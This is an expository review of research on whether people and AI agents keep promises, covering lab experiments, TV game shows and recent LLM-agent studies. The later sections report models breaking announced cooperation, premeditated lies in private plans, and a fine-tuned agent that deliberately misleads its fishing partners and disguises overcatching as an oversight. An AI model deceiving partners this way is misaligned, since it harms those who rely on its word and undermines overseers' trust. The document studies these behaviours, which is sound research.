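People who play a one-shot game several times, each time with a new partner, have no reputation to protect but can learn what others are like. In Vanberg's experiment, their rate of cooperation fell by an estimated 2 percentage points or so a round, or roughly 14 points between the first round and the eighth. The regressions control for whether the dictator had promised and for the dictator's belief about what the recipient expected, so neither fewer promises nor lower expectations can explain the decline.

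Disappointment is one possible cause. Recipients learned only what they earned, not what the dictator had chosen. But dictators rolled about 61% of the time overall, and a roll left the recipient with nothing only one time in six, so a recipient who got nothing could infer with about 80% confidence that the dictator had kept the money. After a few such rounds, she may have felt less obliged to be generous when her own turn came.

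The decline applies to dictators in general. The regressions don't test whether promises themselves have less effect as people gain experience, which would matter most to anyone who relied on them repeatedly. Eight rounds also don't show where the decline would stop. The averages in these experiments combine early and later rounds, so they probably overstate how cooperatively people behave once they know the game well.

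### Binding pledges, deposits and the price of an agreement

*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which strangers made public statements before an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action, and some kinds of communication didn't help. The fall is surprising if people keep most of their free promises, because one might expect them to cooperate even more when they can bind themselves.

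This may be because a player who binds herself to cooperate unconditionally can no longer threaten to defect if her partner cheats, so he has less reason to cooperate.

The same problem affects binding pledges in groups, which Chen and Komorita studied in 1994. In the earlier public goods game with five players, contributions of 1 and a multiplier of 3, a player who pledges 1 must contribute it and gets 0.6 back, whatever the others do. If her pledge binds nobody else, she is better off pledging nothing.

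Gerber and Wichardt (2009) proposed a way around this. Each member of a group first decides whether to pay a deposit, which she gets back if she contributes. If anyone declines, those who paid get their deposits back and nobody is bound. Defecting saves a player 0.4 in the example, so a deposit above 0.4 is enough to make her contribute. Paying the deposit is also in her interest if the group would not cooperate otherwise, because each of the five players earns 2 if they all pay and nothing if any of them declines. In the evolutionary model's terms, the participation threshold F is five, the size of the group, and the deposit is the compensation δ.

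Cherry and McEvoy tested refundable deposits in a laboratory experiment in 2013. Like Chen and Komorita, they charged nothing for arranging an agreement, so neither experiment tests the upper limit on ε, the cost of arranging one.

The Jena game would suit such a test. With b = 5 and c = 2, proposers should in theory do better than agreement free-riders only if ε is below 2(b − c)/3, or 2 euros. An experimenter could charge the proposer 1 euro in some sessions and 3 euros in others. At 1 euro, compensation would have to average more than 2.75 euros per encounter to deter fake committers. Since only one of the two players can break the agreement, a dictator who broke it would have to pay more than 5.50 euros.

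Real players would probably need less compensation than that. If a dictator's conscience makes defecting feel as bad as losing 3 euros, compensation of slightly more than 1 euro is enough to make him roll. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues report that Krupka and colleagues, using a related game, estimated that people value honouring an informal agreement at about 10% of their earnings. That is too little on its own to persuade the average dictator in Jena, who would have to give up 4 euros out of 14, but it would reduce the compensation needed. However, people who can pay their way out of a promise may feel less bound by it.

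Conscience may also reduce what people are willing to pay for an enforceable agreement, because they gain less from enforcement if their partners would keep a promise anyway. In the theory, a proposer who doesn't make an enforceable agreement gets nothing, so in the Jena game she could pay up to b − c, or 3 euros, without losing money. But if partners keep 73% of their free promises, an honest player already gains 5 × 0.73 − 2, or 1.65 euros, without enforcement. An agreement that nobody broke would then be worth at most 1.35 euros more to her. If partners keep only 59%, as in the later experiment, she could pay up to 2.05 euros.

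## Promises on television game shows

On some television game shows, contestants have talked openly with their partner and then had to decide whether to keep a promise, with thousands of pounds at stake and millions of people watching.

In the final round of the British show *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009, two contestants talked briefly and then each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. The table gives the row player's winnings for a jackpot of £4,000.

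| | Partner splits | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Player splits | £2,000 | £0 |
| Player steals | £4,000 | £0 |

This is a weak form of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose partner steals gets nothing either way. In a donation game cooperating always costs c, but here it costs half the jackpot if the partner splits and nothing if he steals. A player who thinks her partner will split with probability p expects £2,000p from splitting and £4,000p from stealing. The more she trusts him, the more she expects to gain by stealing, from £400 if p is 0.2 to £1,600 if p is 0.8.

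Contestants also can't refuse to play, so these shows can't reveal how often distrust would lead people to turn down an agreement.

### Large jackpots and small ones

Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 contestants in 287 of the 288 episodes that aired. The median jackpot was £4,300, about eleven weeks' pay for a typical British worker, but a few very large jackpots raised the average to £13,416. The largest was £100,150, which a trainee accountant called Sarah stole from a collection agent called Stephen.

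Overall, 53% of contestants split. Both contestants split in 31% of episodes, one stole from the other in 44%, and both stole in 25%.

Cooperation between strangers doesn't disappear when the stakes are high. When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73% of contestants chose to split. The rate fell to about 45% for larger sums and then stayed roughly level. Van den Assem and colleagues call this a "big peanuts" effect, because a few hundred pounds would be a large sum in a laboratory but looks trivial on a show where contestants had just been hoping for tens of thousands. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) studied the American show *Friend or Foe*, which ended with a similar game, and found that almost half the contestants cooperated, whether they were playing for $200 or more than $10,000.

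The exact rate is less informative, because Van den Assem and colleagues couldn't rule out that the way contestants were selected affected the average. The producers of *Golden Balls* chose contestants from auditions to get "a good mix of characters", and the contestants voted two of the original four off the show before the final.

Differences between contestants may be a better guide to who will split. At age 20, men were 22 percentage points less likely to split than women. Men became more cooperative with age, and from 46 onwards they were significantly more likely to split than women. Contestants whose partner had earlier voted to remove them were about 21 points less likely to split, although only 28 people were in that position.

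Lies in the earlier rounds, by contrast, didn't predict whether the liar would steal, and they didn't make the partner less willing to split. In those rounds, contestants had to announce how much money their hidden balls contained, and everyone found out afterwards who had lied. Among the finalists, 41% had lied in the first round and 36% in the second. Contestants seem to have regarded these lies as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. A reputation for lying in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone will keep a promise in another.

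### Partners who don't respond to a promise

Just over half of the finalists explicitly promised to split, and those who did were 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others. Nothing else that van den Assem and colleagues measured predicted cooperation as reliably. If the gap was about the same for all contestants, roughly two thirds of those who promised kept their word, and just over a third of the others split. These rates are close to those among students playing for a few euros.

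Yet a promise didn't make the partner more likely to split. If anything, contestants were about 8 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had promised to split, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006), in *A Public Dilemma*, also found no positive response to promises on a Dutch show with the same payoffs, and they suggest that the audience may be the reason. Suppose a contestant would give up £1,000 to avoid looking greedy on television. With a jackpot of £4,000, splitting costs her £2,000 if her partner splits and nothing if her partner steals, so she splits only if she thinks the chance that her partner will split is below one half. A convincing promise from her partner would then make her more likely to steal.

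A player who dislikes unequal outcomes has a reason to split only if she thinks her partner is more likely to split than to steal, because the outcome is unequal whenever one player splits and the other steals. On the Dutch show only 43% of players split, so Belot and colleagues concluded that a dislike of inequality can't fully explain why players split. The players' decisions were also practically independent of each other. Both split in 19% of episodes, compared with the 18% expected by chance.

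Van den Assem and colleagues lean towards the simpler explanation that contestants are bad at forecasting what their partner will do. Contestants evidently cared how their partner had treated them, since they retaliated against hostile votes. Experience may help with forecasting. On *Friend or Foe*, contestants who could have watched earlier episodes cooperated more when they had reason to expect cooperation. Van den Assem and colleagues looked for a similar change on *Golden Balls* but found none.

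If contestants do split more readily with a partner who is likely to steal, announcing a plan to steal might be a good strategy. Belot and colleagues considered this but never saw anyone try it on the Dutch show. Priceonomics' *How do you convince someone you're honest?* describes an episode of *Golden Balls* in which a contestant called Nick did. He told his partner, Ibrahim, that he would certainly steal the £13,600 and would share it after the show if Ibrahim chose to split. If Ibrahim believed him, he would get nothing by stealing but might get half the money by splitting. An ordinary promise to split, by contrast, tempts a partner who believes it to steal. Both men split, so Nick's announcement was false.

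### Statements that a liar can defend

Contestants say many things that fall short of a promise. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classifies what *Golden Balls* finalists said by whether they stated their choice explicitly or only implied it, and by whether they made it depend on the partner.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will split" | "I will split if you split" |
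| Implicit | "I came here to split" | "I want us to split" |

The classification is based on the idea that people who are about to steal want to hide it but dislike lying, so they prefer statements they can later defend as true. A contestant who says "I will split" and then steals has plainly lied. One who said "I came here to split" can claim she changed her mind, and one who said "I will split if you split" can claim she expected her partner to steal. Such excuses may ease her conscience as well as protect her reputation, but contestants who intend to split don't need them.

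An earlier version of the study, in Turmunkh's doctoral thesis, *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (2017), gives the size of the differences. Contestants who made an explicit, unconditional statement were 22 points more likely to split, and those who made an implicit, unconditional one were 12 points more likely. Conditional statements did not predict splitting, nor did the number of statements after accounting for their type. The published version also found that contestants who used conditional or implicit wording were less likely to cooperate.

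"I want us to split" is probably the closest thing on the show to a commitment proposal, but it is the type of statement that did not predict whether the speaker would cooperate. When nothing binds the speaker, making her cooperation conditional on her partner's mainly gives her an excuse to defect.

The results fit the idea that liars choose words that leave them a way out, but they don't prove it. A contestant who hasn't made up her mind may honestly say that she wants to split, and then give in to temptation. By Marsili's definition she hasn't lied, because she neither promised anything nor planned to defect. The researchers knew what each contestant said and did, but not what she intended at the time. The distinction hardly matters to the partner, because "I will split" is a better sign of cooperation than "I want to split" in either case.

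The statement "I will split" might be weaker evidence that a player will split if partners always insisted on hearing it, because players who planned to steal would then have to say it too or give themselves away by refusing.

### Promises made on request

The Dutch show *Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet?* ("Will he share or not?") ran for 69 episodes in 2002. Five contestants answered quiz questions, and the best of the last three chose one of the other two as a partner for the final. The median jackpot was 1,683 euros, more than a month's income for a typical Dutch worker. Each finalist made a short speech to the other, and in some episodes the presenter asked one or both of them outright whether they would share. All but one of the players who were asked said yes.

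Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, give the results for all 138 finalists.

| | Players | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Promised voluntarily | 45 | 73% |
| Promised when the presenter asked | 19 | 26% |
| Made no promise | 74 | 28% |

(The paper's own table has the first two group sizes the other way round, but that would contradict both its text and the overall sharing rate of 43%.)

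Players who volunteered a promise were far more likely to share than other players, while those who promised on request behaved like those who had promised nothing. *Promises and cooperation* (2010) concludes that people don't want to volunteer a lie but may have few scruples about telling one when somebody asks.

The table shows no sign that the presenter's question raised the sharing rate above 28%, as it should have if making a promise were enough to make people share. This suggests that much of the gap between players who volunteered a promise and players who didn't comes from who chooses to promise, rather than from the promise itself.

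However, the group had only 19 players, so the true rate after a prompted promise could plausibly be from about 12% to 49%. The presenter also didn't choose whom to prompt at random. He may have asked players who were avoiding the subject, and some of them might have shared even less often without the prompt. People may also feel less bound by a promise they were asked to make.

Contestants on both shows chose for themselves whether to make a promise. The gaps of 31 points in Britain and about 45 in the Netherlands are therefore good evidence that a voluntary promise predicts cooperation when the stakes are high, but much weaker evidence that it causes cooperation. The laboratory experiments with switched partners are better suited to testing causation. The British study estimated the effects of promises and stakes separately, so it also remains unclear whether promises become less reliable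 as the jackpot grows.

### Can observers tell who will share?

A partner may believe a promise and steal anyway, so her failure to respond to it doesn't prove that she disbelieved it. Belot and colleagues therefore turned to observers who had nothing to gain from the jackpot. They showed 169 people, mainly students, episodes of the Dutch show, most of them shortened, and asked them how likely each finalist was to share. The observers predicted once before the finalists' speeches and once after, and earned more for accurate predictions.

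Belot and colleagues asked the observers what share of all players on the show had cooperated. Their average answer was 43%, which was exactly right, but their average prediction for the individuals they watched was 52%. People apparently seem more trustworthy to someone who has seen them than they do in the abstract.

The observers were somewhat able to tell who would share. On average, they gave players who went on to share a probability of sharing 7 percentage points higher than players who didn't. They correctly expected women to share more often than men, but underestimated the difference. If any prediction above 50% counts as a prediction of sharing, they were right only 52% of the time, while predicting theft in every case would have been right 57% of the time.

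Observers couldn't tell who was lying after a voluntary promise, but Belot and colleagues report that observers did better when the presenter's question had prompted the promise. The average prediction rose by 10 points after a true prompted promise and fell by 4 after a false one. The researchers call this the Columbo effect, after the television detective who surprises suspects with one last question.

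The evidence for it is thin. Before the speeches, observers mistakenly rated the liars in this group higher than the honest players, at 56% against 43%. Afterwards they rated the honest players at 53% and the liars at 52%. The question helped observers correct their mistake, but they still couldn't tell the two apart. The figures for true promises also come from only 35 predictions, covering roughly five players.

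The observers mostly missed the clues in what players said. A voluntary promise raised their predictions by about 5 points, although players who made one were about 45 points more likely to share. The recipients in the Los Angeles experiment had also put too little faith in promises. Without any skill at reading faces, an observer who believed every voluntary promise and expected everyone else to steal would have been right about 72% of the time, though this rule has the benefit of hindsight.

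## Experiments on whether AI agents keep their promises

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it becomes an agent when software lets it act as well as write. To have an agent play a game, researchers describe the rules in a prompt, ask for a message or a move, and calculate the payoffs. If the game continues, they include the results in the next prompt. The payoffs are only numbers in the text, so researchers usually tell the agent to maximize its total payoff.

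Human behaviour is a poor guide to how these agents play. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with results from human experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model either cooperated at a rate far above the human range of 20% to 50% or never cooperated.

### Announcements that the experimenters assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games with groups of three to five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. The other players existed only in the prompt, and breaking the announcement carried no penalty. The researchers tested every distinct combination of announcements, asked each model five times and recorded its most common answer.

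On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and group size made almost no difference.

A model whose actions did not depend on its announcements would depart from them 66.7% of the time on average. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and each announcement came up equally often, so such a model would match its announcement half the time in the two-action games and one time in six in the six-action games. GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements at exactly the average rate, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were within three percentage points of it, so their announcements seem to have had little influence on what they did.

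A model can depart from what it announced without hurting anyone. In one of the games, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose a model has announced that it will catch two fish and the others have announced four each. If everyone does as announced, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model catches only one and the others still catch four each, the lake survives and the model earns 1. Shi and colleagues count this as a lie, but they classify lies by who gains, assuming that the others do what they announced.

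| Effect of breaking the announcement | How often models took such an opening |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The model does not gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

### The two social dilemmas

Only two of the six games are clearly social dilemmas. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 5 more than the cheap one to the person who eats it but adds 6 to the bill, most of which the others pay. Each player gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The other dilemma is a public goods game in which each player has five tokens and contributions to the group are multiplied by 1.5.

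In the remaining games, cooperating can be in a player's own interest. For example, a fisherman who takes too much may destroy his own catch, and a player in the volunteer's dilemma does better by volunteering if nobody else will.

The table shows the two dilemmas separately, using the rates Shi and colleagues report for each game and group size. The diner's dilemma columns are based on only twelve cases per model.

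| Model | Broke its announcement, all six games | Promised the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one | Announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one | Contributed less than it promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 75% | 0% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 100% | 8% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
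| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 25% | 100% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 42% | 25% | 0% |

On average, the models broke 77% of their promises to order the cheap dish and 66% of their promises to contribute. Both figures are far above the 38.4% average in the earlier table, apparently because that average includes games in which models rarely took opportunities that hurt the group. They are also well above the rates at which people broke free promises in laboratory experiments.

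The overall rate doesn't reliably show how a model treats its partners. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B have similar overall rates, but Llama usually ordered the cheap dish, whatever it had announced, while Qwen3-235B broke every promise to cooperate in both dilemmas.

### What the one-shot results can't show

Shi and colleagues wrote the promises into the models' prompts so that every model would face the same cases. A model that broke one was therefore departing from an assigned line, not a promise it had made itself. The researchers expect that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but that may be wrong. On the Dutch television show, for example, promises that contestants made only when asked didn't predict sharing.

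The prompt also included two instructions for the model to maximise its own payoff, one in the rules and one in the general instructions, and didn't mention honesty. In a social dilemma, a model that follows these instructions has to break any promise to cooperate. The experiment measures obedience as well as honesty, so it can't show how often the same models would break a promise if their instructions left the choice open.

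### Whether the models mention their promises

Shi and colleagues asked each model to briefly explain its choice. For each of the 20,428 individual answers that departed from an announcement, they had another model, GPT-5.1, rate how far the explanation showed awareness of the departure.

| Score | What the explanation does | Share of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't mention the announcement | 50% |
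| 2 | Mentions it but not the departure from it | 4% |
| 3 | Acknowledges the change in neutral words | 30% |
| 4 | Uses words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 5% |
| 5 | Reasons strategically, for instance about privacy or others' likely lies | 12% |

The researchers conclude that most promise-breaking occurs without verbalised awareness and resembles unreflective pursuit of payoffs more than deliberate deception. But only 54% of cases scored 1 or 2, and that majority depends on a few models. The share was 89% for GPT-5-nano and 85% for GPT-5-mini, but 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Qwen3-235B. It exceeded half in four of the nine models.

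A brief explanation can also leave out things that influenced the choice, or fail to match it. Qwen3-30B once argued that it should honour its announcement and catch no fish, but its recorded choice was five, which looks more like a mistake than a lie.

### Plan, announce, act

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents plan to break their word. The agents wrote their own announcements and played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds, each with three stages.

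1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do and what it will tell the others.
2. The agents announce their actions one after another, and each sees the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its action.

Afterwards, the agents learned what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings appeared in the next round's prompt. The study covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in 126 conditions, 18 with groups of identical models and 108 with mixed groups. Each condition had twenty runs.

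In groups of identical models, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%. Claude never broke one in the weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the smallest effort in the group and players benefit from coordinating honestly. Llama broke nearly all of its announcements in a game about visiting a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than half the players go. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT, for example, broke 97% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma but 15% in the weakest-link game.

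Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from it. In the two social dilemmas, about 97% of broken announcements were premeditated, and agents who planned to break their word almost always did. Across all six games, about 79% were premeditated. The main exceptions were games in which an agent can have a good reason to react to what others say. In the volunteer's dilemma, only about 5% of GPT's broken announcements were premeditated.

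By Marsili's definition, a premeditated false promise is a lie, so these agents resemble the fake committers of the evolutionary models more closely than people who change their minds do. However, the design may have encouraged such plans. The first prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two can differ. The last prompt included a reminder of the agent's plan. The researchers describe the premeditation as self-reported, because a written plan may not reveal how the model reaches its decision.

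Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the point in a model's reasoning at which it decides to deceive. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model continue fifty times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. They tested four fairly small reasoning models in five situations, such as selling a faulty car, where deception was advantageous but nobody asked for it. Depending on the model, the reasoning behind 16% to 58% of deceptive answers contained a sentence at which the chance of deception jumped by more than 30 percentage points. On average, the first such jump came roughly 60% of the way through the reasoning. A model can therefore start reasoning without a settled plan to deceive and have one by the end. None of the situations involved a promise to cooperate, so the figures can't be applied directly to broken promises.

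### Honest defectors and cooperative liars

In the repeated public goods game, GPT and Claude broke almost all their announcements in the first round and very few by the last. The payoffs show two different developments behind this apparent growth in trustworthiness. Each group's average payoff is 5 plus half its average contribution, so the contributions can be calculated from the payoffs.

| Model | Broken announcements, first round | Last round | Average contribution out of 5, first round | Last round |
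|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT agents stopped making false promises and truthfully announced that they would contribute almost nothing. Claude agents became honest and began to contribute. Llama agents kept breaking their promises, and their contributions shrank.

Claude's behavior in the diner's dilemma was closer to GPT's in the public goods game. It ordered the expensive dish almost every time, breaking all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. More honest announcements help a partner who only wants to know what an agent will do, but the group earns no more than before. Where agents respond to each other over many rounds, an honest warning can still be useful. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes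 an agent that announced it was defecting that round but hoped to cooperate from then on, after which both players returned to cooperation.

The Llama agents did the opposite in the diner's dilemma, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one in nearly every round. They broke 98% of their announcements, slightly more than GPT agents did, but earned an average of 2.99 each, almost the full payoff from mutual cooperation. GPT agents ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2. The Llama agents had mostly planned the mismatch, so they lied in the strict sense, but they didn't betray the other players. It is unclear why they lied. They also gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07, where 1 means a player will definitely defect or lie, so they were evidently rating each other's announcements rather than the cooperation they were getting.

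The relevant measure of betrayal in a social dilemma is how often an agent promises to cooperate and then defects, not how often it breaks announcements of any kind.

### Groups that mix different models

Llama agents tended to order the cheap dish, which gave them low payoffs when they played with other models. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. A single Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents averaged 5.99, not far below the maximum of 6.80.

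Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so in any round a player who orders the expensive dish earns exactly 5 more than one who orders the cheap dish. The payoff gaps therefore mean that the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap dish 31 percentage points more often than its GPT partners and 52 points more often than its Claude partners.

Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to differences in how models interpret announcements. They argue that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and cooperates when others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. The evidence for this is mixed. When the lone Llama agent announced first, its order matched its partners' announcements 52% of the time with GPT and 55% with Claude, little better than chance. In all-Llama groups, agents ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. Llama may simply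 be more inclined to order the cheap dish, regardless of what others announce.

One result was also in the opposite direction. When two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents averaged 1.53, which is hard to reconcile with how either model behaved elsewhere.

The gaps were even larger in the bar game. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 7.40 when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, while the Llama agents averaged about 0.04. They apparently stayed at home, which earns nothing, and left the bar to Claude. But Claude's visits did not reduce their payoffs, whereas in the diner's dilemma a player who orders modestly directly subsidizes another's dinner. In the public goods game, no gap exceeded 0.45.

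The other agents in a group can also change how honest an agent is without making it more cooperative. A single GPT agent that announced first among four Claude agents broke 21% of its announcements, compared with 97% among other GPT agents. Its payoff was still 2, because all the agents were ordering the expensive dish.

### Agents that mostly keep their word

Other experiments have found far fewer broken promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a public goods game for twenty rounds and wrote their own messages. In some versions, one agent was a manager who could punish or reward the others. Across the paper's experiments, Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises, about ten times the rate of any of the other five models.

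Seyedin and colleagues' prompt also told agents to maximise their own earnings, so that instruction alone can't explain the high rates of broken promises in the studies by Shi and colleagues. Both groups tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which contributed less than promised in 56% of cases when Shi and colleagues assigned its promises. In the experiments in which Seyedin and colleagues varied the visibility of punishment, it broke at most 2% of the promises it wrote itself.

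Several differences could account for this. Agents who meet for twenty rounds, sometimes under a manager, have more to lose by cheating. Seyedin and colleagues also ignored small shortfalls, whereas Shi and colleagues counted any difference. Under the prompt that Seyedin and colleagues published, agents give their message and their contribution in a single reply. They can still lie, but they never have to act on a promise after hearing what everyone else has promised.

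Messages also made agents more cooperative. The share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public messages. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, also found more cooperation when small open models exchanged free messages, including in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They didn't measure whether the agents kept their word.

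Seyedin and colleagues argue that this honesty is fragile. When everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke no promises. When a punished agent wasn't told who had punished it, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of theirs, respectively. DeepSeek V3 broke none in either case, and Qwen broke about 21% in both. The changes are small, though, and each figure comes from only five runs. The researchers advise caution about differences of a few points.

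### Can training or instructions make promises more reliable?

Training can make AI agents' promises less reliable. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. In one set of documents, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The researchers then placed one trained agent in a fishing game with four agents based on the original model. The five shared a lake for up to twelve months and discussed their catches each month.

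In every run, the agent trained on exploitative users privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. It caught more than it had promised in 82% of the months that followed a promise about its catch. In one run, it agreed to catch ten tons but privately settled on twelve, reasoning that it could pass off such a small excess as an oversight. It then apologised and promised to keep to the limit next time, but exceeded it again. All fifteen groups with such an agent destroyed their fish stock before the year ended.

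When one agent in the group had instead been trained on helpful users, fourteen of fifteen groups lasted the year, and that agent caught about as much as its partners. Groups made up entirely of the original model always lasted the year, so this result doesn't show that the training improved promise-keeping. Groups made up entirely of agents trained on helpful users lasted the year in only six of fifteen runs.

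Merrill and Srivastava suppressed deception by altering some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of a text the model draws on. They altered fewer than a tenth of the heads at the critical sentences, and this worked even in situations that they hadn't used to choose the heads. It is not yet known whether the same change would make an agent keep a promise to cooperate.

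Clear rules and good records can prevent another kind of failure. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace chat where people told them to drop or resume a promised task. The paper argues that only the person who received a promise should be able to release the agent from it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them, while larger ones dropped promises on anyone's direct word. Stating the rule in the prompt corrected much of this, and agents that also kept a record of their commitments could apply it without outside help. These agents had no selfish reason to break a promise, so the remedy addresses confusion rather than temptation. (*Empty Commitments* deals with yet another problem, *Empty Commitments* (2026) being a study of agents that promise what they cannot deliver.)

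Asking an agent how committed it is seems of little use. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models said they were strongly committed to a policy in every run, then violated it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the answer was always the same, it couldn't be used to predict which runs would contain a violation.

Shi and colleagues propose testing systems that keep track of promises or penalise agents for breaking them. A simpler test would be to repeat their experiments with a prompt that asks agents to keep their word, or one that doesn't tell them to maximise their payoff. Newer models are also worth including, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 have successors. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but their tests involved apologies, not promises.

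## Experiments on trust and binding agreements with AI agents

An AI agent's promise helps its partner only if the promise is reliable, and it leads to cooperation only if the partner trusts it. Recent experiments have studied how people respond to an AI's promises, how AI agents respond to each other's messages, and what happens when agents can make agreements that are harder to break.

### People who play with an AI

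Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people in two British university laboratories play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and each point was worth 8 pence in the one game that counted for payment. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each person played seven such games, and the AI started each one with no memory of the others.

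The messages were not binding, but playing repeatedly gives a player a reason to keep a promise. Suppose her partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. With the second type, she expects 150 points if she cooperates throughout and 105 if she always defects. With a partner who always defects, she expects 68 if she cooperates in the first round and 85 if she doesn't. She should therefore start by cooperating if she thinks there is at least a 27% chance that her partner is the second type.

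The table shows how often people cooperated and which strategies best fitted their choices. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action, and grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. (Two rarer strategies account for the remainder.)

| Partner and chat | People cooperated | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
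| AI, no chat | 49% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

A single conversation produced nearly all of the effect of chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chat added little because there was little to repair. The AI opened with cooperation about nine times in ten or more in every version, so people who defected without chat mostly did so against a willing partner. Some of them apparently learned this by playing. Without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and in 52% in the last three.

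People cooperated somewhat more with the AI than with another person, but in the last three games the difference was only 3 points. Location could affect both comparisons, because the games with AI chat took place in Lancaster and those without chat or with a human partner took place in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect location to make no difference, since the two student populations are similar.

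The strategies suggest that people reciprocated with a human partner and cooperated unconditionally with the AI. But every strategy in the table except "always defect" looks the same until somebody defects, and only about 16% of rounds with AI chat came after a defection. So many people who seemed to trust the AI unconditionally may have been ready to retaliate but never had cause to.

### Did people believe the AI?

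Anwar and Georgalos found that chat raised cooperation by more than 30 points in the first round of a game, before the AI had acted, so the conversation itself must have changed people's decisions. People may have believed the AI or felt bound by what they had said themselves, but they weren't asked what they expected the AI to do.

People may cooperate less with an AI because they doubt it or because they are more willing to exploit it, and older experiments cited by Anwar and Georgalos show why the two are hard to separate. Karpus and colleagues found that people in one-shot games without communication cooperated less with an AI than with a human and felt less guilt about exploiting it, even though they expected it to be just as cooperative, so disbelief did not explain the difference. Bogliacino and colleagues found that people put less faith in individual promises when an AI had generated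 them, although overall trust was similar.

People also made promises to the AI less often. When they could chat before every round, 27% of their contributions to a conversation with the AI contained a promise, compared with 45% when the partner was human. The published significance test compares the 45% with the 39% from games in which people talked to the AI only once, so it doesn't settle whether the difference between 27% and 45% is real.

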